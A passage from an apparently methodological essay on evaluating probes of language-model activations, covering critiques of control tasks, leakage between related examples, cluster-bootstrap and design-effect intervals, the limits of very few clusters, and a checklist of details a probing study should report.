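where H(T) is the uncertainty before seeing the activation and H_q is the probe's expected log loss. A better probe has a lower loss and brings the bound closer to the truth. On this view a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, and asking whether the probe "just learned the task" makes no sense.

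Pimentel and colleagues also criticise the control task. Real words can be ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but the control task gives each word a single tag. The best possible solution is therefore a lookup table that returns the tag seen in training, or the most common tag if the word is unseen. This means selectivity rewards probes that are bad at memorising. Knowing a language involves memorising words, so they ask why a probe should lose credit for doing the same.

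Their alternative changes the input instead of the labels. They compare a probe on the full activations with one on word vectors that are the same in every sentence. For part-of-speech tags, the activations of BERT, another early language model, were more informative than the word vectors in only five of eleven languages, and by less than 9%.

*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argues, with a proof and experiments, that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent controls. Pimentel and colleagues concede part of the case for simple probes. They argue that activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the language model. How easily a probe can extract that information is still of interest, but they leave others to define ease of extraction.

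*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control-task accuracy fell substantially when a random language model replaced the trained one. Control accuracy therefore depends on the activations as well as the probe, contrary to Hewitt and Liang's earlier claim that only the probe can learn a control task. This dependence is a problem for measuring the probe alone, but it helps in detecting leakage, because the leak also depends on both the probe and how strongly the activations identify a cluster.

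Whether a probe should get credit for memorisation depends on the claim. A tagger that remembers words is useful because most words in a new sentence are familiar, but remembering the answers to 100 questions doesn't help with the 101st. The argument for using the most accurate probe also assumes that the test loss estimates the loss in the population of interest. If the claim is about new questions, a row-level split makes H_q too low, so the supposed lower bound can exceed the true value.

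### Intervals that resample sources

An interval can be too narrow even after a perfectly grouped split. A probe's predictions on six wordings of the same test question are likely to be right or wrong together, so they provide less evidence than predictions on six separate questions.

Let r be the correlation of correctness between two rows of one cluster, and let every cluster have m rows. The variance of the accuracy is then larger than for independent rows by the design effect,

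1 + (m − 1)r.

For 2,000 test rows in clusters of five with a within-cluster correlation of r = 0.5, the design effect is 3, so the effective sample size is 2,000/3, or about 667. At an accuracy of 70%, the 95% interval widens from ±2.0 to ±3.5 points. If the probe always got every row in a cluster right or every row wrong, the effective sample size would be 400, the number of clusters.

This r differs from the ρ in the earlier algebra, which measures how similar the activations are, and it can be negative. A probe that gives both members of every matched pair the same label is right about exactly one of them, so r is −1 and the design effect for m = 2 is zero. Accuracy is then 50% in every sample of pairs, so an interval that treats rows as independent would be too wide.

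The cluster bootstrap works for AUROC and for clusters of unequal size, which the formula doesn't cover. The researcher draws G sources at random, with replacement, from the G test sources and takes all the rows of each. A source drawn twice contributes its rows twice. The researcher then computes the score, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range of the middle 95% of scores as the interval. When comparing two probes, the researcher should use the same draws for both.

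*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* resamples questions in this way because it has up to four answers to each. In one test, the probe had to score a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question. It succeeded in 74% of 73 pairs, with an interval of 64% to 83%. The pairs came from only 43 questions, but treating them as independent would have given nearly the same interval. Yen's intervals also hardly changed, since 67 positive claims came from 63 people. This resampling matters more for data like that of Li and colleagues, who had up to six responses to each prompt and resampled the prompts 20,000 times.

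These intervals are usually computed from saved predictions, so they don't include the effect of retraining or of dividing the folds differently. In Kirin's study, the fold assignment depended on how the computer broke ties. Over 31 random tie orders, the gain from adding activations to a baseline varied little, from 0.052 to 0.064, but its interval excluded zero in 16 cases and included it in the other 15. A reader who saw only one of these results could not have known that the tie order affected whether the interval excluded zero.

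### Very few clusters

The bootstrap becomes unreliable when there are only a handful of sources. Suppose a probe's accuracies on five held-out repositories of equal size are 59%, 62%, 68%, 71% and 80%, with a mean of 68%. Resampling the repositories gives an interval of about 62% to 74%. The usual t-interval, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from five values, runs from 58% to 78%. With 30 sources, the widths of the two intervals would differ by only about 6%.

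AUROC is undefined for a bootstrap sample with no positive rows. If only two of ten sources contain positive rows, this happens in about 11% of samples when sources are resampled. Dropping those samples hides how little evidence there is.

When there are few sources, a permutation test can't produce a very small p-value. Six sources, three of each label, allow only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't be below 0.05. Eight sources, four of each label, allow 70, for a minimum of 0.014. Nested selection is also unreliable, since each inner fold may hold a single source and the chosen layer may depend on which source that is. In such cases it makes sense to fix the layer in advance, show the score for every source and make no claim about sources in general.

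### What a paper should report

Baygin and colleagues think it is not enough to say that a study used ten-fold cross-validation. They also ask for the independent unit, the class counts, the selection procedure and the data used to fit each preprocessing step. The following details would let readers of a probing study judge the effect of related examples. The entries are invented and assume a dataset of 100 questions, each in six wordings.

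| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Grouping key and claim | Base question, for a claim about new questions from this benchmark |
| Clusters per fold | 20 questions, 10 with each label, in 120 rows |
| Crossing count | No question crosses in any outer or inner fold, but 12 of 15 templates do |
| Selection | Layer and penalty chosen in inner folds by question; layers 14, 14, 15, 14 and 17 selected |
| Scores under both splits | 81% by row, 66% by question |
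| One random label per question | 69% by row, 50% by question |
| Interval | 58% to 74%, from 2,000 resamples of questions |

The two scores should come from the same rows, settings and training-set size, or the gap between them could have another cause. The crossing count is reliable only if identifiers are unique. Kirin excluded 195 maths items because their identifiers, built from row numbers, repeated across parts of the source dataset and appeared on both sides of the split.
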